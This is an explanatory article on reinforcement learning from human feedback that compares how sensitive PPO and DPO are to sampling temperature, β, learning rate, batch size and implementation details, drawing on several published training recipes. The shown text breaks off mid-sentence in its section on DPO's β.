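# How sensitive PPO and DPO are to sampling temperature and hyperparameters

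## What do PPO and DPO optimise, and what must be set by hand?

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with the sort of text that surrounds such questions on web pages. Developers usually change this in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first trains the model to imitate good example replies. Preference training then uses comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two replies to the same prompt, to shift the model towards the kind of reply people prefer.

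Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2017, is the long-standing choice for the second stage, in a pipeline called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method of that name, DPO, as a simpler substitute that needs almost no tuning and tolerates changes in sampling temperature better than PPO. Both methods learn from the same comparisons and aim at the same target, but they optimise for it in very different ways, which determines the hyperparameters that must be set by hand.

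### From one comparison to a shared objective

Take a prompt $x$, say a Reddit post that needs a summary, and two candidate summaries. An annotator prefers one of them, $y_w$, to the other, $y_l$. The comparison reveals which summary is better but not by how much, so both methods need an assumption that turns comparisons into scores. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives every reply a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

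$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two replies have equal scores, annotators pick each one 50% of the time. If one reply scores 1 point higher, they pick it 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change them. DPO relies on this property.

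A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Developers typically start from a copy of the SFT model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to minimise $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over all the pairs.

With a score in hand, the obvious plan is to train the language model, now called the policy $\pi_\theta$, to produce high-scoring replies. On its own this goes wrong, because the reward model is only trustworthy on text like the text it learned from. So the objective has a second term:

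$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen model that is usually the SFT model itself, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

$P(y)$ is the policy's probability for reply $y$ to the prompt, and $Q(y)$ is the reference model's. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model is the average, over replies sampled from the policy, of the log ratio of the policy's probability for the reply to the reference model's. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence.

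This form of the objective for language models goes back to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which gives several reasons for the KL term. The term rewards varied output and keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is valid. In some of the paper's tasks, annotators judged only style, so the KL term also had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

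The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Maximising the objective is the same as minimising the average of $\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-\frac{r}{\beta}$ over the policy's replies. Substituting the definition of $\pi^*$ turns that average into $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. Only the KL term depends on the policy, and it reaches its minimum, zero, exactly when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximises the objective.

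The optimal policy is the reference model with each reply's probability reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by β. If the reference model finds two replies equally likely and one has a reward one point higher, the optimal policy produces the better reply 2.7 times as often as the other when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often when β = 0.1. β therefore acts as a kind of temperature on the reward, and a comment in the code of Rafailov and colleagues calls it a "temperature", but it is a different quantity from the sampling temperature.

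Only the ratio $r/\beta$ appears in the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A β value from one PPO project is therefore of little use in another unless the two reward models score on a similar scale. To keep the scale steady, Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward model's scores to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's samples.

Computing the optimum directly is infeasible because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible reply. In the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, replies are 24 tokens long with a vocabulary of 50,257, so there are more than $10^{112}$ possible replies. PPO and DPO avoid computing this sum in different ways.

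### One step of PPO

PPO approaches the optimum through many small updates, each based on fresh samples. It needs four networks at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value network, which forecasts rewards (Zheng, Dou et al., 2023, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*).

In each PPO step, the policy samples a reply to every prompt in a batch, token by token, at some rollout temperature. The reward model then gives each reply one score, taken at the special token that ends it. A reply that reaches the length limit without that token has no valid score. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) give such replies a fixed score of −1, which also discourages rambling.

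Next comes the KL penalty. The program computes

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

and since the log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the penalty splits into one small charge per token (or a small bonus, where the policy has made the token less likely than the reference model does). The score itself lands on the last token only. A 50-token reply thus yields 50 rewards, 49 of which consist of nothing but KL charges.

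That leaves the problem of credit. If a summary scores well, which of its tokens deserve reinforcement? The value network supplies a baseline. At each token it forecasts the total reward still to come, and the advantage of a token is how much better things went than the forecast. If the network expected 0.4 and the rest of the reply earned 1.0, the advantage is 0.6 and the token should become likelier. The standard estimator, generalised advantage estimation (GAE), builds this up from one-step forecast errors:

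$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

$V(s_t)$ is the value network's forecast after the text so far, $r_t$ is the reward on the current token, and γ is a discount factor that language-model code often leaves at 1. The choice of λ is a trade-off between systematic error and noise. At λ = 0, the estimate relies on the next forecast, so it has little noise but inherits every error of the value network. At λ = 1, it uses the actual outcome of the reply, which makes it correct on average but much noisier.

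Now the policy can learn. For each sampled token PPO takes the ratio $\rho_t$ between the token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that produced the batch, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

averaged over tokens. Say ε = 0.2 and a token had probability 0.10 when the policy sampled it. With a positive advantage, the update raises that probability until it passes 0.12, after which the objective goes flat and this token contributes no gradient. With a negative advantage the push stops below 0.08. The minimum in the formula keeps the gradient alive in the opposite case: if a good token has somehow dropped below 0.08, nothing blocks the correction.

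At the first gradient step on a batch, the ratio equals 1 for every token because the policy has not changed yet. Huang and colleagues disable dropout, the random silencing of units during training, partly because it would make the ratio differ from 1 at this step. Clipping can therefore only have an effect when the program takes several gradient steps on the same batch. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives one to four steps as common practice. The program trains the value network alongside the policy, to reduce the squared difference between its forecasts and the rewards that followed. It then discards the batch and samples a new one from the updated policy.

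The clip range and β both limit how far the policy moves, but they measure that movement from different models. The clip range applies to changes from the policy a few gradient steps earlier, so its baseline moves with every batch. β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the baseline for the whole run. Many small clipped updates can still take the policy arbitrarily far from the reference model, and only the β term penalises that drift.

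A fixed β does not fix the distance, though. Ziegler and colleagues therefore also used a variant in which the practitioner chooses a target KL divergence and a controller adjusts β after each batch:

$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\Big),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

If the policy has drifted further than a chosen target, β rises by at most 2% per update. The practitioner sets this target instead of β, and it directly specifies how far the policy should drift.

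Some newer variants of PPO drop the value network. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), developed by DeepSeek, samples several replies to each prompt and compares each reply's score with the group's average, as Lambert explains. This removes two settings, λ and the value network's learning rate, and adds the group size.

### DPO: the same target without the loop

DPO starts from the closed-form optimum and reads it backwards. The formula says which policy is best for a given reward. Write $h^*(y)=\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the log-ratio of a reply: how much likelier, on a log scale, the best policy makes it than the reference model does. Taking logarithms of the closed form and rearranging gives the reward for which a given policy is best:

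$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big(h^*(y)+\log Z(x)\big)$$

The intractable $Z(x)$ is still there. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley–Terry model looks only at the difference between two replies to one prompt, so it cancels:

$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h^*(y_w)-h^*(y_l)\,]\big)$$

What remains is a statement about annotators' choices with no reward model in it. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, which turns $h^*$ into $h_\theta$, and maximising the likelihood of the recorded choices gives the DPO loss:

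$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

DPO needs four numbers for each pair of replies: the log-probability of each reply under the policy and under the reference model. Both replies are already in the data set, so the policy never has to generate anything. The scaled log-ratio $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ serves as the reward, so DPO needs no separate reward model. It also needs no value network, because there are no sampled rewards to smooth. The reference model's log-probabilities never change, so a program can compute them once and store them, as Lambert notes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, an earlier web version of his chapter on DPO. Training then requires only one model in memory.

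Each DPO gradient step raises the log-probability of the preferred reply $y_w$ and lowers that of the rejected reply $y_l$, weighted by $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$, where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the two replies. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the sigmoid factor is one half for every pair. The factor rises towards 1 for pairs that the policy ranks wrongly and falls towards 0 once the policy ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin.

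β has moved from a penalty on samples to a multiplier inside a loss, and its effect there is easy to compute. For the policy to imply a 73% preference for $y_w$, the gap inside the sigmoid must be 1. With β = 0.5 the log-ratios of the two replies must then differ by 2, and with β = 0.1 by 10. A smaller β makes the policy move further to express the same preference, which agrees with the closed form.

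DPO's equivalence with the PPO objective holds only if annotators behave as Bradley–Terry describes and the preference pairs provide enough information about the replies the policy will go on to produce. DPO never samples from the policy, so training does not measure the KL divergence on the policy's own output. Lambert writes that β sets the KL distance explicitly in DPO, which is true of the ideal solution. A real run stops after a finite number of gradient steps, so the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes over the data) also affect how far the policy moves from the reference model.

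### Temperature, top-k and top-p

Everything so far treats a model as a distribution over replies. In practice the model outputs one real number per vocabulary entry, the logits $u_i$, and a sampling rule turns them into a next token. Temperature $T$ enters through the softmax formula:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j\exp(u_j/T)}$$

Suppose the vocabulary had three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0.

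| Temperature | Token A (logit 2) | Token B (logit 1) | Token C (logit 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 77.1% | 18.5% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

The formula is undefined at $T=0$, so code takes the most likely token instead (greedy decoding). Temperature changes the probability of unlikely tokens but not the ranking of the tokens, and the effect adds up over a whole reply. If ten tokens in a row were sampled from these same logits, token C would appear at least once in 15% of replies at temperature 0.5, 61% at temperature 1 and 87% at temperature 2. One bad token can derail the rest of a reply, since every later token depends on it.

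Truncation removes the least likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. In the example at temperature 1, top-k with $k=2$ leaves A with 73% and B with 27%. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p, or nucleus, sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$ and rescales in the same way. The number of tokens kept depends on the shape of the distribution. With $p=0.9$ at temperature 1, A and B together reach 91%, so C is dropped. If temperature 2 is applied first, A and B reach only about 81%, so C is kept. A description of how somebody sampled therefore needs to include the truncation settings as well as the temperature.

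The listed sampling temperature can also mislead if the model's logits have already been rescaled. Ziegler and colleagues divided the initial model's logits by 0.7 once, before training, and sampled at $T=1$ from then on. Huang and colleagues list a sampling temperature of 0.7. Both policies start out producing text at temperature 0.7 relative to the original model, even though their configuration files differ.

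### The settings side by side

Huang and colleagues trained models with both PPO and DPO on the same Reddit summarisation data, so their hyperparameter values are a convenient example. These values are not necessarily the best ones.

| Setting | What it governs | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy learning rate | Size of each gradient step | $3\times10^{-6}$ | $3\times10^{-6}$ |
| Value-network learning rate | How fast the forecasts follow the policy | $3\times10^{-6}$, with a weight of 0.1 on the value loss | none |
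| β, or a KL target in PPO | Pull towards the reference model | β = 0.05 | β = 0.05 |
| Clip range ε | How far one batch can push a token's probability | 0.2 | none |
| GAE λ | Noise against forecast error in the advantages | 0.95 | none |
| Batch size | Data per round of updates | 512 sampled replies | 64 pairs |
| Minibatches per batch | How finely to divide a batch for updates | 1 | none |
| Epochs | Reuse of the data | 4 per batch | 1 over the data set |
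| Reward normalisation | Scale and centre of the scores | mean of 0 on human-written summaries; further rescaling optional | none |
| Advantage normalisation | Scale of the policy update | mean 0, standard deviation 1 in each minibatch | none |
| Rollout temperature | Variety of the training samples | 0.7 | none |
| Reference model | Starting point and anchor | SFT model | SFT model |

Other teams use different settings. Zheng and colleagues gave the value network a learning rate more than three times the policy's ($1.65\times10^{-6}$ against $5\times10^{-7}$), sampled 128 replies at a time and trained on them in batches of 32. For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and β = 0.1 by default, but β = 0.5 for summarisation, ten times the value in the table for the same kind of task. When somebody else collected the preference pairs, DPO users must also choose a reference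 model. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model that produced the replies if it is available, and otherwise fine-tune a model on the preferred replies alone.

The table slightly undercounts PPO's settings because it leaves out the reward model's training run, which has its own learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. Several PPO settings also interact. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation changes their scale, and so changes the effect of a given β. More epochs or minibatches mean more gradient steps on old samples, which is when the clip range starts to matter.

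Still, the number of rows is a poor measure of sensitivity. A method with two settings is harder to use than one with a dozen if the two work only in a narrow range that changes with the model and the data, while almost any reasonable values work for the dozen.

### Three kinds of sensitivity

For chat and summarisation, the usual outcome for measuring sensitivity is the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's reply to a stated comparison reply. The judge may be a person or another language model. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, with human-written summaries as the comparison in one task and the annotators' preferred replies in another. A win rate can't be interpreted without knowing the judge and the comparison reply, and it also depends on how the evaluator sampled the model.

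Sensitivity to training hyperparameters is how much that outcome changes when someone retrains with a different learning rate, β, batch size or similar setting. Each setting tested requires a full training run, so published sweeps tend to be small.

Rollout temperature is a training setting, but it deserves separate treatment because it changes the data that PPO learns from. DPO has no such setting during training. However, the responses in its preference pairs were sampled at some temperature, which still affects what DPO learns and which the person running DPO often cannot change.

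Decoding temperature applies to the finished model. An evaluator can sample the same weights at 0, 0.5 or 1, so testing its effect requires more evaluation but no retraining. The 2023 claim about temperature concerns only decoding temperature. Robustness to decoding temperature and robustness to training hyperparameters are separate properties, and neither implies the other. For example, a policy can keep its win rate across decoding temperatures even if its training recipe fails when the learning rate doubles.

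## Why is PPO hard to tune?

In supervised fine-tuning, a bad gradient step does limited damage because the training examples stay the same and the next batch pulls the model back. PPO lacks this protection because the policy generates the examples it learns from. Zheng and colleagues add that language makes the reward sparse, with one score for a whole reply, and gives the policy a space of words too large to explore fully. Sun (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*, gives similar reasons but also credits PPO with being more stable than off-policy value-based methods, which learn from samples that other or older policies produced. PPO learns from samples produced by a nearly current policy and keeps its updates small. It is therefore harder to tune than supervised training, but not necessarily harder than other reinforcement learning methods.

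### The policy writes its own training data

Suppose several replies in one batch happen to open with the same phrase and score well. The update makes the phrase more likely, so the next batch contains more of it and fewer other openings. If the phrase doesn't improve the replies, later batches should correct the mistake, because replies with it will score no better than replies without it. But that comparison is only possible if both kinds of reply are sampled. Another opening with a probability of 1% appears about five times in a batch of 512 replies. At 0.01%, it appears about once in twenty batches, so the policy has almost no chance to learn that it was the better choice.

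A practitioner sees entropy fall in the logs. Entropy measures how spread out the policy's next-token distributions are, and it reaches zero when the policy gives one token all the probability. Some decline is normal, since training is supposed to favour good replies over bad ones. A decline towards zero is a bad sign because the policy's replies to a prompt are then nearly identical, so their scores hardly differ and there is little to learn from.

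An update that is too large moves the policy to text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the scores are close to arbitrary. The next update uses those scores and can move the policy even further away. The KL divergence from the reference model then jumps within a few steps, and the samples may turn into repetition or broken text.

The learning rate, the clip range and the number of gradient steps per batch determine how much one batch can change the policy. A low clip range can't make up for a learning rate that is far too high, because clipping has no effect on the first gradient step of each batch. The size of that step depends on the learning rate. If it raises a good token's probability from 0.10 to 0.30, clipping blocks any further increase but doesn't undo the first one.

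Zheng and colleagues compared many PPO implementations and concluded that policy constraints, which limit how far the policy moves, are the key factor in making PPO work. They combined the implementation choices that helped into a variant called PPO-max, calibrated so that the choices do not interfere with one another. PPO-max allowed longer training on more data than plain PPO, and they report results comparable to ChatGPT's from models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

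### The value network lags behind

The value network predicts the reward that the current policy will earn, so its target changes whenever the policy improves. Suppose it still predicts 0.4 on a prompt where the policy's replies now earn 1.0 on average. A reply that earns 0.7 is worse than average, but its advantage is +0.3, so the update makes it more likely. This error would cancel over infinitely many samples, because raising every reply's probability in proportion to how often it occurs leaves the distribution unchanged, but in a finite batch it pushes the policy towards the replies it happened to sample.

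Most implementations subtract the average advantage, which removes errors in the value model's predictions that are the same for every prompt, but not errors that differ between prompts. If λ is below 1, these predictions also replace part of the actual outcome, so their errors no longer cancel even on average.

A value loss that stays high or climbs is the symptom to look for. Many programs also log explained variance, the share of variation in returns that the forecasts account for. A figure near 1 is good, while a figure of 0 or below means the forecasts are no better than a constant.

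PPO also depends on how the value network is initialized. If it starts from the SFT model, its output layer is new, so its first predictions are arbitrary and the earliest policy updates are based on noise. Starting from the reward model avoids some of this, because that network already estimates how well a finished reply will score. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tried both for *AlpacaFarm*, a framework that uses prompted language models as a cheap substitute for human annotators. In their preliminary experiments, starting from the reward model raised the reward much more effectively. Huang and colleagues also started from the reward model, and after training their value network behaved like a reward model that scores every token. They clipped changes in its predictions with a separate range of 0.2, which is another setting to choose.

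### β can be wrong in either direction

When β is too high, PPO is safe but improves the model little. At β = 5, if two replies are equally likely under the SFT model and one has a reward one point higher, the optimal policy produces that reply only 1.2 times as often as the other. The KL divergence stays near zero, the reward barely changes, and the finished model writes much like the SFT model.

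When β is too low, the policy finds replies that the reward model overrates, and the reward keeps rising after the quality of the replies has started to fall. Dubois and colleagues measured this with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The reward and the win rate both increased at first, but as PPO training continued, the win rate fell while the reward kept rising. A full run had 390 PPO steps, but their best model trained on noisy simulated preferences came from step 40, so keeping the last checkpoint would have given a worse model.

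When the decline begins depends on the annotators. Dubois and colleagues saw it with human preferences and with a pool of 13 simulated annotators whose answers they flipped 25% of the time. They saw no decline when a single GPT-4 prompt supplied all the preferences. They suspect that disagreement among annotators makes the reward model less accurate, which leaves more errors to exploit.

They tuned β separately for the two main data sources and chose 0.02 for human preferences and 0.002 for simulated ones, a tenfold difference with the same model and algorithm. They note that a suitable value depends on the scale of the rewards and on the early-stopping rule. Stopping early also limits how far the policy can move, so a low β does less harm in a short run.

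β affects variety as well. The KL divergence splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=-H(\pi_\theta)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $H$ is the policy's entropy over replies. Subtracting β times the KL divergence from the reward therefore adds β times the entropy. For this reason Zheng and colleagues describe the penalty as an entropy bonus that stops the policy from settling too soon on one kind of reply. Lowering β weakens that bonus, so a run with too little KL penalty can show rising reward and falling entropy together.

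Zheng and colleagues found three measurements more informative about stability than the reward or the loss: the KL divergence from the SFT model, the length of the replies, and their perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a model. Length is the easiest of these to check but the hardest to interpret. In the experiments of Dubois and colleagues, PPO more than doubled the average length of replies, but human annotators also preferred the longer of two replies 62% of the time. Longer replies may be better, or the policy may have learned that length alone raises the reward. Finding out which requires a separate judge or a person reading samples.

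### The batch determines the noise

PPO estimates the direction of each update from a sample of replies. The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so cutting the batch from 512 replies to 128 doubles the noise. Noisier estimates need a lower learning rate, because a large step in a badly estimated direction does more harm than a small one. If the learning rate is too high for the noise, the reward jumps up and down between steps and the KL divergence grows without a matching gain in reward. When a run won't converge, β and the batch size are usually the first settings to revisit.

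Normalising the advantages can make the noise worse. Many PPO implementations rescale the advantages in each minibatch to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a minibatch has four replies with advantages of 0.01, −0.01, 0.02 and −0.02, which are practically ties, rescaling turns them into about 0.63, −0.63, 1.26 and −1.26. Advantages of 1, −1, 2 and −2 rescale to the same numbers, so the policy learns as much from meaningless differences as from real ones. The problem fades as the minibatch grows, because hundreds of replies almost never all tie.

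Dubois and colleagues found that per-minibatch normalisation made training unstable when minibatches were small. They instead normalised over all 512 replies in a PPO step, then took gradient steps on 256 replies at a time. Huang and colleagues used one minibatch per batch, which makes the two forms of normalisation the same. A team that copied Huang and colleagues' settings but split the batch to save memory could bring back the instability, even though splitting the batch seems unrelated to it.

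### Small details with large effects

PPO can also fail because of implementation details. Zheng and colleagues review research outside language modelling suggesting that much of PPO's advantage in reward comes from small code-level modifications. Huang and colleagues documented more than 20 such details for language models, and a minor mistake in several of them can look like a badly chosen hyperparameter.

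Dropout can make PPO harder to tune. If a team leaves it on, the same policy can give the same token a probability of 0.10 on one pass through the network and 0.125 on the next. The ratio is then 1.25 even though the policy has learned nothing. If the token has a positive advantage, PPO drops its gradient, as if the policy had already moved too far. The KL penalty also becomes unreliable because it depends on the same log-probabilities. Teams can catch this problem by checking that the ratios are 1 and the KL divergence is 0 at the first step, apart from rounding. The same check catches a program that records the old probabilities at a rollout temperature of 0.7 and computes the new ones at temperature 1.

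Padding causes a subtler problem. Programs pad short replies to a common length, and many use the end-of-text token as padding. In those programs, the SFT loss ignores the real end-of-text token along with the padding, so the model never learns to stop. During PPO, the model then often reaches the length limit and receives the fixed score of −1 for unfinished replies. If most replies in a batch get this score, the scores carry almost no information about quality. The practitioner sees maximum-length replies and a reward stuck near −1, and may well mistake the padding bug for a badly chosen learning rate.

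Using the same token for padding and end-of-text can also corrupt the scores of replies that end properly. Away from the end-of-text token, the reward model's outputs are almost always negative. For one summary in the paper, the output was 0.65 at the end-of-text token, 0.24 at the question mark just before it and −1.83 at the word before that. The program reads the score one place before the first padding token. If the two tokens are the same, that place is the question mark, and the program returns 0.24. PPO would then train on an output that the reward model was never trained to make meaningful, and no error message would appear.

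Some details have little effect. Padding on the left instead of the right changed the largest reward model's average score by about 0.0005. Others change the style of the output. When Huang and colleagues divided the rewards by their standard deviation, the trained models wrote shorter summaries and won less often. Between summaries of similar length, the models trained with and without this step performed about equally well. If the evaluation had ignored length, the lower win rate would have looked like a result of worse training, when it came mostly from the shorter summaries.

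### A reproduction without a sweep

Despite all these ways to fail, PPO may not need a long search for good settings. The main evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who set out to reproduce a 2020 OpenAI project that trained models to summarise Reddit posts. OpenAI had run separate hyperparameter sweeps for SFT, the reward model and PPO, but Huang and colleagues ran no sweep and used a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$ for all three stages.

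They trained models from the open Pythia family with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They ran the whole pipeline with four random seeds, which determine the random choices in a run, at each size, for a total of twelve PPO runs. Each run sampled a million summaries, going through the 116,722 training posts about eight and a half times. GPT-3.5 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

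The win rate rose with model size, and the best 6.9-billion-parameter model won almost 80% of the time. The two larger sizes also outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. Part of the gain could reflect length, since the PPO models wrote longer summaries than the SFT models and won more often when their summaries were longer. But the PPO models still beat the SFT models when Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar relative length.

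Two of the four runs at the smallest size failed. Their KL divergence reached about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. In the failed samples, words ran together without spaces. Summaries have at most 53 tokens, so a KL divergence of 85 means that the policy made its chosen tokens, on a geometric average, about five times as likely as the SFT model did. At β = 0.05, the penalty for a divergence of 85 was 4.25 points. Even after subtracting the penalty, the failed runs ended with a higher total reward than the others, so PPO had successfully optimised an objective that rewarded bad summaries.

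The reward models may explain why this happened at the smallest size. The 1-billion-parameter reward model matched human preferences in 63% of validation pairs, against 69% for the largest. It matched the preferences of GPT-3.5, the eventual judge, only about 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while the two larger reward models matched them 73% and 77% of the time. A higher β might have limited the damage, but no learning rate could have made the smallest reward model match the judge. Zheng and colleagues make the general point that the reward model's quality sets an upper bound on the policy's quality.

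The ten other runs show that a careful implementation can work across a sevenfold range of model sizes with one configuration. The configuration also worked despite some variation in the spread of the rewards. The 6.9-billion-parameter reward model's scores had a standard deviation of 1.91, and the 2.8-billion-parameter model's had one of 1.36, so the same β was about 40% larger relative to the spread of rewards for the 2.8-billion-parameter policy.

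This is weaker evidence about sensitivity than it may seem. Apart from the learning rate, Huang and colleagues took their PPO settings largely from the OpenAI project, so they benefited from its sweep. They also tested only one learning rate, so their results don't show what would have happened at $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-5}$. Other teams have succeeded with quite different values. Zheng and colleagues used a policy learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, while Dubois and colleagues used $10^{-5}$, which is twenty times as high. The spread could mean that PPO tolerates a wide range of learning rates, or that each team found a value that suited its own models, data and batch size. We can't tell which by comparing separate recipes, and Dubois and colleagues say that they tuned theirs for stability and speed.

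### What simpler successors remove

Some of this difficulty would disappear if PPO could do without some of its parts. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues argue in *Back to Basics* (2024) that it can. PPO's machinery exists to control noisy gradients and destructive updates, and in their view both problems are milder when training starts from a capable fine-tuned model than when it starts from a random policy. They return to REINFORCE, an older and simpler reinforcement-learning method, in a form called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). The policy writes $k$ replies to each prompt, and the baseline for each reply is the average score of the others:

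$$\hat A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j$$

GRPO subtracts the whole group's average score and, in its standard form, divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four replies score 1, 2, 3 and 6. RLOO gives them advantages of −2.67, −1.33, 0 and 4, and GRPO gives −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. The ranking is the same, but GRPO puts the advantages for every prompt on the same scale, even when the replies' scores hardly differ.

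Mistral, a French AI company, published a detailed test of these choices in *Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). The company used a modified GRPO to train models to reason through mathematics and programming problems. A program checked whether each answer was correct, so there was no preference-trained reward model to exploit in the way described above.

| Setting | RLOO, basic form | GRPO, standard form | GRPO in *Magistral* |
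|---|---|---|---|
| Value network and its settings | removed | removed | removed |
| GAE λ | removed | removed | removed |
| Clip range | removed | kept | kept, with a higher upper limit |
| β | kept | kept | removed |
| Advantage normalisation | none | within each group | within each minibatch |
| Policy learning rate, batch size, rollout temperature | kept | kept | kept |
| Replies per prompt | new | new | new |

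Removing the value network prevents stale value estimates, since the baseline now comes from fresh replies to the same prompt, but the policy still generates its own training data. When the reward comes from a preference model, the policy can also exploit that model's errors, and practitioners still have to choose β. Rastogi and colleagues dropped the KL penalty because the policy moved far from its starting point anyway, the penalty mostly hindered training, and the reference model used computing power. That is reasonable when a program can check the answers, but it gives little support for dropping the penalty when the reward is an imperfect model of human preferences.

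Rastogi and colleagues tested the effect of batch size in Magistral, which generates replies continuously during training, so some replies come from slightly outdated versions of the policy. Using a model with 3 billion parameters, they kept 4,096 replies in progress and tried batches and minibatches of 1,024 to 8,192. With one minibatch per batch, batch size made little difference as long as it was large enough, although training became less stable at 1,024. Splitting a batch of 8,192 into more than two minibatches lowered the reward, and the drop was larger than the effect of simply using smaller batches. The likely cause is therefore the extra gradient steps on ageing samples, a weakness PPO shares, rather than the smaller number of replies in each step.

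Advantage normalisation mattered less. In Magistral, Rastogi and colleagues compared normalising advantages within a minibatch, within a group and not at all, and found no significant difference in evaluation results or in the growth of reply length. This doesn't contradict the instability in AlpacaFarm, which arose with small minibatches, because Magistral's minibatches held thousands of replies.

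Keeping entropy up still took manual work. A common remedy is to add an entropy bonus to the objective, scaled by a coefficient. In the Magistral experiments, entropy fell despite the bonus when the training data contained only mathematics, but grew excessively with the same coefficient when the data mixed mathematics and code. Rastogi and colleagues abandoned the bonus and instead raised the upper clip limit, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. They describe careful tuning of this limit as crucial for stability. They adjusted it between 0.26 and 0.28 while training the larger model and chose 0.3 for the smaller one, whose replies varied much less at the start.

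## How sensitive is DPO to its learning rate and β?

DPO avoids the feedback loop that makes PPO fragile, because a bad update doesn't change its preference pairs. But it also doesn't evaluate the policy's own outputs during training. β, the learning rate and the number of steps together determine how far the policy moves from the reference model, so a good value for one depends on the other two.

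### How β sets the stopping point

Call the quantity inside the sigmoid of the DPO loss the margin, $m=\beta\,[h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)]$, where $h_\theta(y)$ is again the log-ratio of the policy's probability for a reply to the reference model's. The gradient of the loss on one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

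The factor $\sigma(-m)$, which starts at one half, has fallen to 0.12 at a margin of 2, so the pair has lost about three quarters of its initial influence. How far the policy must move to reach that margin depends on β:

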